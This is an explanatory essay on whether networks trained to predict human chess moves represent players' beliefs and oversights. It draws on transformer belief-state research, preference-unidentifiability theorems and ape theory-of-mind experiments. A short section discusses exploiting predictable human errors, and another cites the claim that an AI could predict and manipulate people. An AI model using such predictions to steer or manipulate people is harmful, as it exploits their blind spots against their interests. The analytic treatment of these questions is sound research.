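# Predicting a player's moves and modelling a player's mind in game-playing networks

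## Two ways to model a player

Neural networks that predict human play learn from records of games between people. For each position, they give a probability for every legal move. Chess has supplied most of the data. People played over a billion games online in 2019 alone (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*), and websites keep every move along with the players' ratings. Researchers have built similar predictors for other games, including Go, poker and small games designed for psychology experiments. All these networks predict behaviour, but it is a separate question whether they also represent something about the person, such as the person's plan or a threat the person has failed to notice.

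A short game shows the difficulty. White opens with a pawn to e4, Black replies with a pawn to e5, and White brings the queen out to g4. Black then moves a pawn from d7 to d6, which opens the diagonal between the bishop on c8 and White's undefended queen. White, who is rated 1100, develops a bishop to c4 and loses the queen on the next move. Suppose a network trained on human games, given White's rating and the position before the mistake, had assigned the bishop move a probability of 60%.

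The figure above is invented, but real networks do make predictions of this kind. Maia Chess's *Introducing Maia* (2020) reports that when a person blunders away a queen, a network called Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. It could not do this if weak players' mistakes were random.

The rating is an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength that rises after wins and falls after losses, and changes more when the result is unexpected. Under the standard formula, player A's expected score against player B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), where A and B are their ratings, so a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 75%. Human ratings run from roughly 500 to 3000. Lichess, the website that supplies most of the chess data in this field, uses a close relative of Elo called Glicko-2. The average rating there in 2020 was 1525, which puts White well down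 the scale. Elo is calculated only from results. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, which uses Elo to score players of a simpler board game, notes that it doesn't account for the quality of individual moves or include any model of how the player thinks.

Now consider what might lie behind the 60%. The network may have picked up a regularity: players at this level, with the queen out early and a bishop free to develop, often develop the bishop. Nothing in that computation stands for what White has or has not seen. Alternatively, the network may represent White as unaware of the attack on the queen and work out the move from there, since someone who thinks the queen is safe will carry on developing. Say it gives a 75% chance that White has missed the attack, an 80% chance that a player who missed it plays the bishop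 move, and no chance that a player who saw it does. Then:

P(bishop to c4) = 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.60

The outputs are identical, so White's actual move is consistent with both accounts. The accounts differ on other questions, such as how much the capture will surprise White, or what White would play if a friend pointed at the black bishop. The move also fits more than one state of mind. White may have missed the attack, or may have noticed the bishop and wrongly believed that something guards g4. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) similarly concludes that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions, cannot fully recover their mental state.

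### Behavioural models

A behavioural model gives the probability of each action in a situation and makes no claim about why the person acts. For chess it is a function p(a | s, r), the probability of move a given the position s and the rating r. Researchers usually fit it by minimising the cross-entropy loss over N recorded moves:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, rᵢ)

The loss for each recorded move is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave that move. A move given 60% has a loss of 0.51, a move given 5% has a loss of 3.00, and a move given 100% has a loss of zero. Suppose ten players rated 1100 reach the position above, and six develop the bishop while four retreat the queen to g3. A network that gives these moves 60% and 40% has an average loss of 0.67, while a more confident one that gives them 90% and 10% has an average loss of 0.98. Training therefore moves the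 probabilities towards the frequencies with which people choose the moves. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) used this loss to train the move output of a chess network that was given the position and both players' ratings.

The formula has no term for a player's reasons, but it does not rule them out. The vast majority of positions in real games occur only once, so a network cannot succeed by storing a table of frequencies. It has to generalize from one position to another. It could do this with a large stock of visual and tactical patterns alone, or it could also use a representation of what players tend to see.

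Some predictors clearly model only a player's moves. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) sorts players into seven skill groups and fits an n-gram model to each, a statistical model of which moves tend to follow a short sequence of earlier moves. It is harder to tell whether deep networks also model the player's thinking. Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, observe that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind a decision. That is true of its design, but the network may have learned to do so during training.

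A network trained to imitate people has a different aim from one trained to win. Engines such as AlphaZero learn by playing against themselves and look for the move most likely to lead to victory, which in the example means saving the queen. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg kept much of AlphaZero's machinery but trained it on human games, so that it predicts the move a person at a given level will make rather than the move a player should make. The same architecture can serve both aims. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses one design for both, trained on engine games in one case and human games in the other.

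### Mental-state models

A mental-state model consists of a description of what a particular player believes, wants, plans or overlooks, and a rule for deriving the player's moves from that description.

Cognitive scientists have written such models by hand. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. Their model evaluates a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth. It then builds a tree of possible continuations, extending the most promising line and cutting branches that look poor. Before each search, it leaves out some patterns at random, which the researchers interpret as lapses of attention. They fitted the model to each of 40 participants, and it predicted 40.8% of the moves they had held back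 from fitting.

The same model also predicted things other than moves, which is more telling. With settings estimated from people's choices, it predicted how long they thought (an average correlation of 0.35). In a further experiment with ten participants, the squares its search visited resembled the squares they looked at (0.54), which a table of move frequencies could not predict.

A rule that derives moves from goals can also work where there are no game records to learn from, and so no move sequences for an n-gram model to count. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested over 1,000 people on 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants. Their model looks one step ahead, scores each move by how far it advances the player's own goal and blocks the opponent's, and then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring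 moves more likely. It generally captured how beginners played.

A player may also have a blind spot, a relevant fact about the position that the player fails to take into account. Blind spots need not be random. In *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, participants looked for winning moves in games of the same family and could try moves on a practice board. They concentrated on winning sequences that their own last move had opened up, and so overlooked the opponent's winning moves. White in the example may have a similar blind spot from concentrating on the g7 pawn that the queen is attacking.

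Mental-state models can predict moves less accurately than plain networks. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) compares a plain network with the four-in-a-row model on data from more than ten million games. The network predicted 41.71% of moves and the cognitive model 34.88%, with losses per move of 1.87 and 2.17 respectively. The cognitive model often missed an immediate threat of defeat and favoured an attractive attack elsewhere, because it had cut the defensive move from its search. People did not systematically do this, which shows that a model framed in terms of attention and planning can still misdescribe how people think. Adding an extra weight for such threats improved the model's fit.

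### Traits, states and two kinds of belief

Skill is a trait, meaning it stays roughly constant during a game. White's ignorance of the bishop's diagonal is a state, which ends as soon as White looks at c8. The four-in-a-row model includes a trait, the player's rate of lapses, and a state, the patterns the player misses on a given move. It draws the missed patterns at random and does not infer which ones the player has overlooked on that move.

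The distinction matters because a network can predict moves well from a player's rating without representing the player's state. *Matilda* (2026) describes networks of the Maia type as capturing the population at a skill level. If such a network gives a 60% chance of a mistake, that may mean only that six in ten players of this strength go wrong, without reflecting anything more about the player at the board.

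In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built the distinction into a network that predicts the behaviour of artificial agents in small grid worlds. One module summarises an agent's behaviour in past episodes as its "character". Another summarises the current episode so far as the agent's "mental state", and a final module uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do. The names describe what the summaries are meant to represent, but the vector called a mental state does not necessarily contain a belief.

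To follow a changing state, a predictor probably needs to see more than the current position. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in chess. Tang and colleagues gave their network only the current position, arguing that it contains everything needed to choose a good move and that earlier moves have little effect on human choices. Monroe and colleagues argue that people form plans which their earlier moves reveal, and they found that including recent positions substantially improved prediction. A history-conditioned network, one that sees earlier moves as well as the position, has the evidence to infer a plan, but it may use that evidence in some other way.

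A network's "belief" here means only information that its internal activity carries and that can affect its output. A first-order belief is the network's own information about the game, such as, in the example, that the bishop attacks the queen. A second-order belief is a representation of what someone else believes, such as that White thinks the queen is safe. The two can contradict each other without any error on the network's part. Rabinowitz and colleagues designed their grid worlds to allow for this. The observing network received the whole grid, while some of the agents saw only their surroundings and could therefore be mistaken about where things were.

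Both players in chess see every piece, so a false belief concerns what follows from the position, such as whether a threat exists, how good a move is, or what the opponent intends. The mistake is a failure to look or to calculate. Poker adds beliefs about hidden cards, so a player can reason well and still be wrong, because the evidence pointed to a weak hand and the opponent held a strong one. A researcher can therefore specify what a poker player could not have known, whereas a chess player could have known everything, and only their behaviour shows what they missed.

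### Probes and interventions

Researchers look for such representations in a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen property from these activations. For example, to test whether the activations encode the answer to "can the opponent capture the queen?", a researcher runs thousands of positions through the network, records the activations, labels each position with the correct answer, and trains the probe on some of the positions. If the probe does well on the rest, the activations contain the information. This doesn't show whether the network uses that information to choose moves.

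A probe's labels determine what it can show. Labels computed from the board test for first-order belief. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing Dumb* that probes read such facts roughly equally well whether a network was imitating weak or strong players. A probe for second-order belief needs labels for what the player thinks, which game records don't contain.

An intervention is a change to a network's activations or weights, made to see how the output changes. Suppose someone found a quantity in the network that seemed to represent "White has noticed the bishop" and increased it. If the 60% comes from a representation of White's ignorance, the bishop move should become much less likely and queen moves more likely. But the same shift could occur if the change only strengthened the network's own information that the queen is under attack. How much the intervention shows therefore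 depends on how strong the researcher's reasons are for thinking that the quantity belongs to White's view of the board.

### What a manipulator would need

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg present the prediction of mistakes as a way to help people, by warning them of positions in which they are likely to go wrong. An opponent could use the same predictions to steer players into those positions. On the second move of the example, Black could have attacked the queen openly with a knight on f6. The quiet pawn move is more dangerous to a player who does not check what it uncovers. Black can discover this from move probabilities alone, by comparing how often players rated 1100 lose the queen after each option. This is exploitation, choosing actions that do well because the other party errs predictably, and in this case a behavioural model is enough to do it.

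A behavioural model may not be enough in a situation unlike any on record, or against a person whose plan departs from what players of that rating usually do. A manipulator might also want to keep a false belief alive over several moves, which seems to require tracking what the victim has noticed so far. These cases may need a mental-state model, or a behavioural model with enough data, and with the history of the game as input, might choose the same moves. Experiments in which a system steers human subjects are directly relevant to this question, as are game engines that win by inducing mistakes.

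## What theory says a good predictor must represent

Two theoretical results bear on whether a network trained on moves will end up modelling the player's mind, and they seem to support opposite answers. The first, from the mathematics of prediction, is that if a process has hidden states, such as a player's plan, the best possible predictor must carry whatever information about those states improves its forecasts. The second, from work on inferring people's goals, is that even a complete record of someone's behaviour is compatible with many different accounts of what they wanted and how they reasoned.

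### A player with two possible plans

Suppose a player is equally likely to have plan A, an attack on the king, or plan B, a quiet game of exchanges. The player makes two moves, each of which is aggressive with probability 0.8 under plan A and 0.2 under plan B. A predictor is given the moves but not the plan.

Before the first move, the chance that it will be aggressive is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. If it does turn out to be aggressive, Bayes' rule gives a new probability for plan A:

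P(A | aggressive) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

The predicted probability of an aggressive second move then rises to 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a quiet first move, the probability of plan A is 0.20 and the probability of an aggressive second move is 0.32.

A 50:50 choice carries 1 bit of uncertainty, and a 68:32 choice carries about 0.90 bits. Seeing the first move therefore lowers the average uncertainty about the second from 1 bit to about 0.90. A predictor given the plan would lower it to 0.72 bits, so seeing one move gives about a third of the benefit of knowing the plan. In the training loss described earlier, which uses natural logarithms, seeing the first move lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63.

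A predictor that ignores the first move stays at 0.50. In real chess, such a predictor would often do better, because the position shows much of what the player has done, and the move history adds only information that isn't visible in the position.

The predictor in this example does not need to represent a plan. The rule "players repeat the kind of move they have just made 68% of the time" gives every pair of moves the same probability as the plan account does. The two accounts first differ at the third move. After two aggressive moves, the plan account gives plan A a probability of 0.94, so it predicts another aggressive move with probability 0.76, while the repetition rule still predicts one with probability 0.68. A more elaborate repetition rule could also produce the 0.76.

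### What the best predictor has to keep

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, work out in general how much of the past a predictor needs. They group together all histories that give the same probabilities for every possible future, and call each group a causal state. The causal state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that knowing it is as useful for prediction as knowing the whole history. They also prove that any other summary that predicts equally well must distinguish between histories in different causal states, though it may also divide a causal state further.

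In the two-plan example, the best forecast depends only on how many more aggressive moves than quiet ones the player has made, not on their order. Ten moves can produce 1,024 different histories but only 11 different values of this difference. A predictor needs to track only the difference, and it will make worse forecasts if it confuses a difference of two with a difference of four.

The proofs assume a process whose statistics stay the same over time, and they concern prediction of the entire future. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that a predictor of only the next few steps can treat two histories as the same, without losing accuracy, if what is likely to follow them differs only after those steps.

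The definition of a causal state also refers only to past and future observations. One player may overlook a threat, while another sees it and gambles that the opponent will not. If both will make the same moves with the same probabilities from then on, telling them apart does not improve predictions of their moves. The theorem therefore covers only differences between players that affect their future moves, and it leaves open how a predictor represents those differences.

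### Belief states inside transformers

The theorem describes an ideal predictor, and a trained network might fall well short of it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the ideal summaries inside small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their training data came from hidden Markov models, simple machines that move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer who knows how the machine works can keep a belief state, meaning a probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far. If η is the row of current probabilities, and T(x) is a matrix giving the chance of each transition together with the symbol x, then seeing x changes the belief state to:

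η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

Here **1** is a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one. The same calculation gives the 0.80 in the two-plan example, where the hidden state never changes. The belief is the observer's, so if the hidden state were a chess player's plan, the belief about that plan would belong to the predictor, not the player.

One of the processes, called Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. The points that an observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear map from its activations to the correct belief states. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states among the activations and fitted the map again, the mapped points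 collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone had not created the pattern.

A second process shows why training a network to predict the next symbol can preserve information about later ones. The process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The value of the first bit doesn't affect the forecast for the second, but it is needed to predict the third. Shai and colleagues found that the network represented such cases differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the correct belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not distances between next-symbol forecasts (0.31). A chess plan can similarly affect the move after next without affecting the next move.

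Much larger networks also represent belief states for new processes introduced in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers overwrote the relevant part of the activations with a different belief state, the models' predictions moved towards those that the new state implied.

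The controls run by Balcells and colleagues show how hard such results are to interpret. For Mess3, the belief state and the next-symbol forecast are linear transformations of each other, so linear probes cannot distinguish which one a network represents. For most types of process, probes scored surprisingly well even on strings with no long-range structure. Some of the decoded information went beyond the next-symbol forecast, but the researchers could not establish that it influenced later predictions.

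Games involve two players who respond to each other. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained small transformers on the joint record of two simple automata, each of which took the other's output as its input. The networks kept a belief state for each automaton in a separate part of their activations. Replacing one automaton's belief state with one from a different sequence closed about 98% of the gap between a forecast that ignored the replacement and the forecast that the new belief state implied. This kind of steering was less effective for some other processes. A chess network could in principle track White and Black separately in the same way.

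However, Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint record of two streams can be described as two agents responding to each other. Such a description would fit a game even if a single program had generated both sides, so a good fit is not evidence that two agents exist. Several such descriptions may fit the same record, and it is not known which one a transformer will tend to learn.

In a brief discussion of chess, Shai and colleagues suggest that belief states correspond to positions, because both players see the whole board and so the position determines the probabilities of all future moves. This holds only if everyone plays alike, in which case a predictor would have nothing about the player to represent. But a player rated 1100 and one rated 2500 will continue differently from the same position. Their remarks on text written by many users fit chess better. They say a predictor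 of such text has to work out both which user is writing and what state that user is currently in, which is close to the distinction between traits and states.

Real networks are also likely to fall short of the ideal. A full belief state for any realistic board game would need more dimensions than the network has, so the network must compress it, and the theory does not yet explain what it will discard. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that the attention mechanism of transformers also modifies the ideal updates. In the two-plan example, knowing the plan lowers the loss by only a tenth of a bit on one move, so a network with limited capacity might lower its loss further by getting better at tactics.

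A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so a linear probe could miss them.

### Forecasts in place of hidden states

An ideal predictor need not refer to hidden states. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) describe the state of a system entirely by forecasts of what someone would observe. Their basic unit is a test, which is a sequence of actions and observations. A test's probability is the chance that those observations follow if someone takes those actions. A set of tests is a predictive state representation if their probabilities determine the probability of every other test.

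Littman and colleagues give the example of a system with five places in a row. A "float" action moves it one place left or right at random, and a "reset" action sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is always 0, except that a reset gives 1 if the system is already at that end. Starting from that end, the probability that a reset gives 1 is 1 before any floats, 0.5 after one or two, 0.375 after three or four, and so on down towards 0.2. A predictor that uses only a fixed number of past steps will eventually fail, because a long run of floats pushes the last reset outside that window. A predictor can instead track a probability for each of the five places, or just two forecasts: the chance that a reset gives 1 now and the chance that it would after one more float. For the linear version of their method, they prove that the number of forecasts needed never exceeds the number of hidden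 states in the smallest hidden-state model.

The two plans can disappear in the same way. Let f be the current forecast that the next move will be aggressive. Some algebra turns the Bayesian calculation into two rules that do not mention plans:

after an aggressive move, f′ = 1 − 0.16 / f

after a quiet move, f′ = 0.16 / (1 − f)

If the forecast starts at 0.50, two aggressive moves raise it to 0.68 and then 0.76, as before, and the agreement continues however long the game lasts. The forecast f and the probability of plan A can also be calculated from each other, since f = 0.2 + 0.6 × P(A), so a probe that can read one can read the other, as with Mess3. A researcher who found this number inside a network could call it "the probability of plan A" or "expected aggression", and the game records would give no reason to prefer either name.

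The names would matter if the plan affected something besides the moves, such as where the player looks or how the player answers a question. Tests can describe what is missing from the data. For example, "If a friend points at the black bishop, White moves the queen" is a valid test, but game records don't include such gestures, so training doesn't directly correct the network's estimate of its probability. The network might still estimate it correctly if it had learned a more general connection between what players notice and what they do.

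### Why behaviour does not fix its explanation

The second result concerns the player's mind rather than the network. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer trying to work out what a person wants. They describe the person with a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation according to what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, a complete rule for what to do in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and false belief. The observer sees only the policy, p(R) = π.

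Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

At least three explanations fit the bishop move that cost White the queen in the earlier example:

| Explanation | What White wants | How White chooses | If a friend points at the black bishop |
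|---|---|---|---|
| Did not see the threat | To win | Looks for attacking moves and overlooks the diagonal | Saves the queen |
| Saw the threat and wanted to lose | To lose | Finds a move that gives up the queen | Still plays the bishop to c4 |
| Moved from habit | Anything | Develops a bishop once the queen is out | Still plays the bishop to c4 |

The second explanation looks weak if White's other moves were sensible, since someone who wants to lose could lose much faster. Armstrong and Mindermann get around this by changing two parts of the ordinary explanation. They reverse the reward function, so that White wants to lose, and replace the planner with one that does, for any goal, what the original planner would do for the opposite goal. White is then exactly as bad at losing as a typical 1100-rated player is at winning, and both explanations predict the same moves in every game.

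Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the reversed explanation or the habit explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. The reversed explanation is almost as simple as the one it reverses, because two minus signs add hardly any code. The habit explanation needs only a program for the policy and a short instruction to ignore the reward function. This is close to the minimum length, because the planner and reward function in any explanation together produce the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself.

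They argue that a realistic explanation is longer because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious those mistakes are. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes the same point by claiming that people's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does.

This step is weaker than the others, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They support it partly by noting that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that centuries of work have not produced a simple recipe for separating aims from errors. But the shortest program for human play might itself use something like aims and oversights, since those are what produce the play. The realistic explanation would then add little complexity. It might even be simpler than the reversed one, though only by the few symbols needed to write the reversal.

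The theorem is about rewards, but the same argument works for beliefs. Whatever White believed about the queen's safety, some decision rule leads from that belief to the bishop move.

### Extra assumptions and more varied evidence

People infer each other's aims all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. One such assumption is fairly safe in chess, which is that someone playing a rated game wants to win. This rules out a player who wanted to lose, but it doesn't tell us whether the move came from habit or oversight, or whether the player failed to see the bishop or wrongly thought that something guarded the queen.

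Assumptions about how people turn rewards into actions can also be wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out, for each standard assumption, how much ambiguity about the reward remains and how far a real person can depart from the assumption before the inferred reward is wrong.

Another reply is to observe people in more varied situations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proposes this for an agent that acts optimally, since two reward functions with the same best route across one landscape may have different best routes across another. Variety alone is not enough when the person is fallible, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even if the observer knows the whole policy, including what White would do after a friend's warning.

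Behaviour in a variety of tasks becomes informative when combined with an assumption that limits the planner. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) assumes that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, so one planner has to account for behaviour in several tasks. For instance, White could also play a chess variant in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces. If White gave up the queen in ordinary chess through skill at losing, White should also do well at the variant.

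The friend's warning works in a similar way. If White saves the queen after the warning, the simple versions of the habit and wanted-to-lose explanations are wrong. A sceptic can repair the habit explanation by adding a habit of responding to warnings, and can make a similar repair after every new observation. But the oversight explanation predicted the change in advance, while the habit explanation had to be amended to fit it. That is a good reason to prefer the oversight explanation, though it relies on a preference for explanations that carry over to new cases, and that preference doesn't come from the behaviour alone.

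Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at the process that produces the behaviour. In their example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from her cards that she is likely to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have inferred from his confidence that he holds an even better hand. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. But the algorithms differ, because one estimates the chance of winning from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. Someone who could read Alice's algorithm could tell which reward she had, provided that the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that.

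*Preferences as an instinctive stance* says that to attribute preferences to someone is to adopt an interpretation of them, and that an AI could predict and manipulate people perfectly while concluding that they are fully rational. This follows if the AI's predictions are already perfect, including predictions of how people would respond to things nobody has tried on them. But a system with limited data has to generalise to those untried cases, and a roughly correct model of what people notice and want may be one of the better ways to do so.

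### What theory leaves to experiment

The two results are compatible because a good predictor may have to retain evidence about a player's plan, yet may be able to store it as a forecast of moves without representing the plan itself. Theory does not determine whether a network trained on real games will learn the plan or only the forecast, or whether either improves accuracy enough to be learned at all.

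Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits what an observer can infer from behaviour alone. Researchers can't inspect White's thoughts, but they can probe and intervene on the activations of a network that predicts White's moves. The result therefore doesn't prevent them from finding out whether the network treats White as unaware of the bishop, which it could do even if White had seen it.

As in the two-plan example, a number inside the network that rises with aggressive moves could still represent either the player's plan or a forecast of their next move. Experiments can help tell which by testing whether the number also affects the network's other predictions about the player, and whether those predictions stay correct in situations unlike the training games. If the number only helps predict the next move, there is no reason to say it represents a plan.

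## What would show that a network attributes mental states

Psychologists who study apes have argued over a similar question since 1978, when Premack and Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. An ape that attributes mental states predicts what another animal will do from what that animal sees, knows or wants, while an ape that reads only behaviour uses visible facts, such as which way the animal is facing. These two ways of predicting correspond closely to a mental-state model and a behavioural model in a network. The tests psychologists devised to distinguish them also apply to networks, as do many of the objections to those tests.

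### Reading minds and reading behaviour

Much of the dispute concerns a food contest that Hare, Call and Tomasello ran in 2001. A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of an enclosure while a person hid food on the subordinate's side of one of two barriers. The subordinate could always watch, but a closed door sometimes blocked the dominant's view. Heyes (2015), in *Animal mindreading*, reports that subordinates were more likely to go for the food when the dominant's door had been closed. They also got the food more often when a new dominant, who had not watched the hiding, replaced the first. Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees understand something about what others see and know.

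Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, object that the subordinate need not think about knowledge. It could reason that the dominant was facing the food, so saw it, so knows where it is, and so will go there, but it would make the same prediction without the two middle steps. An animal that infers knowledge from a visible cue must already recognise the cue, and it can predict the action directly from that. Replacing the dominant doesn't rule out this objection, because the subordinate can also see which animals are present when the food is hidden. In 2007, Penn and Povinelli extended the criticism to the rest of the research on animals.

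The objection applies equally to chess networks. In the earlier example, White's low rating, a quick reply and a record of overlooking long diagonals could all be evidence that White has missed the attack on the queen, but each could also raise the predicted probability of the bishop move directly.

### One variable in place of many links

The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed a way to give the middle steps an explanatory role, and defended it in *Humans are not alone in computing how others see the world* (2013). He compared an animal that reads minds to a scientist who uses an intervening variable, a quantity such as thirst that links several causes to several effects. Going without water, eating dry food and receiving a salt injection all make a rat thirsty, and thirst makes it press a lever for water, drink more and tolerate a bitter taste.

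Suppose six cues each suggest that a player has missed a threat, and the network predicts five things about such a player. Linking every cue directly to every prediction would take 6 × 5 = 30 links. If the cues instead feed one shared variable that drives the predictions, the network needs only 6 + 5 = 11. Adding a seventh cue would take five more direct links, but only one link to the shared variable. Once the network learned that link, the new cue would affect all five predictions correctly.

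*Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) argues that mind-reading has an adaptive advantage because it uses parsimonious models. A network with limited capacity might benefit from such models too.

Whiten suggested testing for such a variable by checking whether a new cue produces the same responses as the familiar ones. Heyes points out that an animal with only direct links between cues and responses can pass this test, because the new cue may look like an old one, or the animal may have met the two together often enough that one brings the other to mind. Animals may also pass by learning during the test. In an older experiment by Povinelli and colleagues, two chimpanzees learned to take advice from a person who had been in the room when food was hidden, and not from one who had been outside. In the transfer test, both people were in the room, but one had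 a bag over his head. The chimpanzees preferred the person without the bag over 30 trials, but they chose at chance in the first five, so they had probably learned a new rule about bags during the test.

In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (2018), Sober proposes looking at two responses together, because data on how often one cue leads to one response cannot show how many variables lie between them. Data on two responses may show whether the responses share a cause. His example combines two experiments in which chimpanzees stole food from a person. They could reach through a clear or an opaque tunnel in one experiment, and through a noisy or a quiet trapdoor in the other.

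Some invented figures show what he has in mind. Say that on half of all occasions a chimpanzee thinks about whether the person will notice. When it does, it picks the opaque tunnel with probability 0.9 and the quiet trapdoor with probability 0.9. Otherwise it picks each with probability 0.5. Over many occasions it makes each choice 70% of the time. If the two choices had separate causes, it would make both on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of occasions. With the shared cause, the figure is:

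0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.53

The correlation between the choices is only about 0.19, so an experimenter would need many trials to detect it. It disappears if one looks only at occasions when the chimpanzee was thinking about being noticed, or only at occasions when it wasn't. Statisticians say that the shared cause "screens off" one effect from the other.

A correlation of this kind would not show that the shared variable is about minds. Andrews (2016) argues in *Snipping or Editing?* that an animal could group quiet trapdoors with opaque tunnels under a concept such as "detection", which doesn't require a mind, since even litmus paper detects acid. Penn and Povinelli required less, and according to Andrews they allowed that treating outwardly different behaviours as one class because the same cognitive state produces them would be genuine evidence of mind-reading.

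### The goggles test

Heyes devised a test in 1998 that removes the familiar behavioural cues. In Povinelli and Vonk's version, a chimpanzee tries on two buckets, one red and one blue. It can see through the blue one but not the red one. The chimpanzee then meets two people wearing the buckets and can beg from either. Povinelli and Vonk require that the cue be arbitrary and that the animal has never watched anyone behave in connection with it. Here, the chimpanzee knows from its own experience that the red bucket blocks sight, but it has never seen how people wearing red buckets act.

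Kano, Krupenye and colleagues reported a version with 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019). They used two cloth barriers that looked identical from a distance, but one was opaque and the other could be seen through from close up. Each ape had about five minutes with one barrier, and a short reminder on the day of the test. All the apes then watched the same video, in which a man sees a character in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes, and goes behind the barrier. The character moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. The man comes back and reaches between the boxes for six seconds.

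If the man could not see through the barrier, he should still believe that the object is in the first box. Kano and colleagues used an eye tracker to measure how long each ape looked at each box, and calculated a score:

(time on first box − time on second box) / (total time on both boxes)

Apes that had met the opaque barrier looked at the first box more than chance would predict (p = 0.019). The others showed no preference (p = 0.42), and the two groups differed (p = 0.033). The evidence is fairly modest, because only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during those six seconds, and the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. An earlier study with blindfolds found similar results in eighteen-month-old infants. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result for dogs.

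The apes had never seen anyone use the barriers, so they could not have learned a rule by watching what people do behind them. The philosopher Robert Lurz suggests that an animal could instead learn whether a barrier blocks a line of sight, and then apply a rule it already had about how others behave when something blocks their view. Andrews suggests that an animal wearing opaque goggles may learn only that it can't do things in them, and expect the same of others. Heyes replies that nobody has independent evidence that animals think about transparency in the way Lurz describes, and that every scientific theory has rivals that fit the same data.

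Kano and colleagues accept that their apes may not represent beliefs in the full sense. An ape could keep track of where the man last encountered the object and expect him to act accordingly. This would be enough to predict a search in the wrong box, but not to predict mistakes about identity, as when someone fails to realise that two descriptions refer to one object.

### Criteria for a variable inside a network

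Networks are easier to study than apes in two ways. Researchers can keep a complete record of the training data, so they know which cues appeared alongside which behaviour in training. They can also look for the intervening variable directly and change it, whereas Sober had to infer it from correlations. They still need a standard for when an internal quantity represents something.

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) gives three conditions for a network's activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests the first condition. To test the second, a researcher can erase the information and check whether performance suffers. To test the third, a researcher can write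 in a false value and check whether the network's output fits that value.

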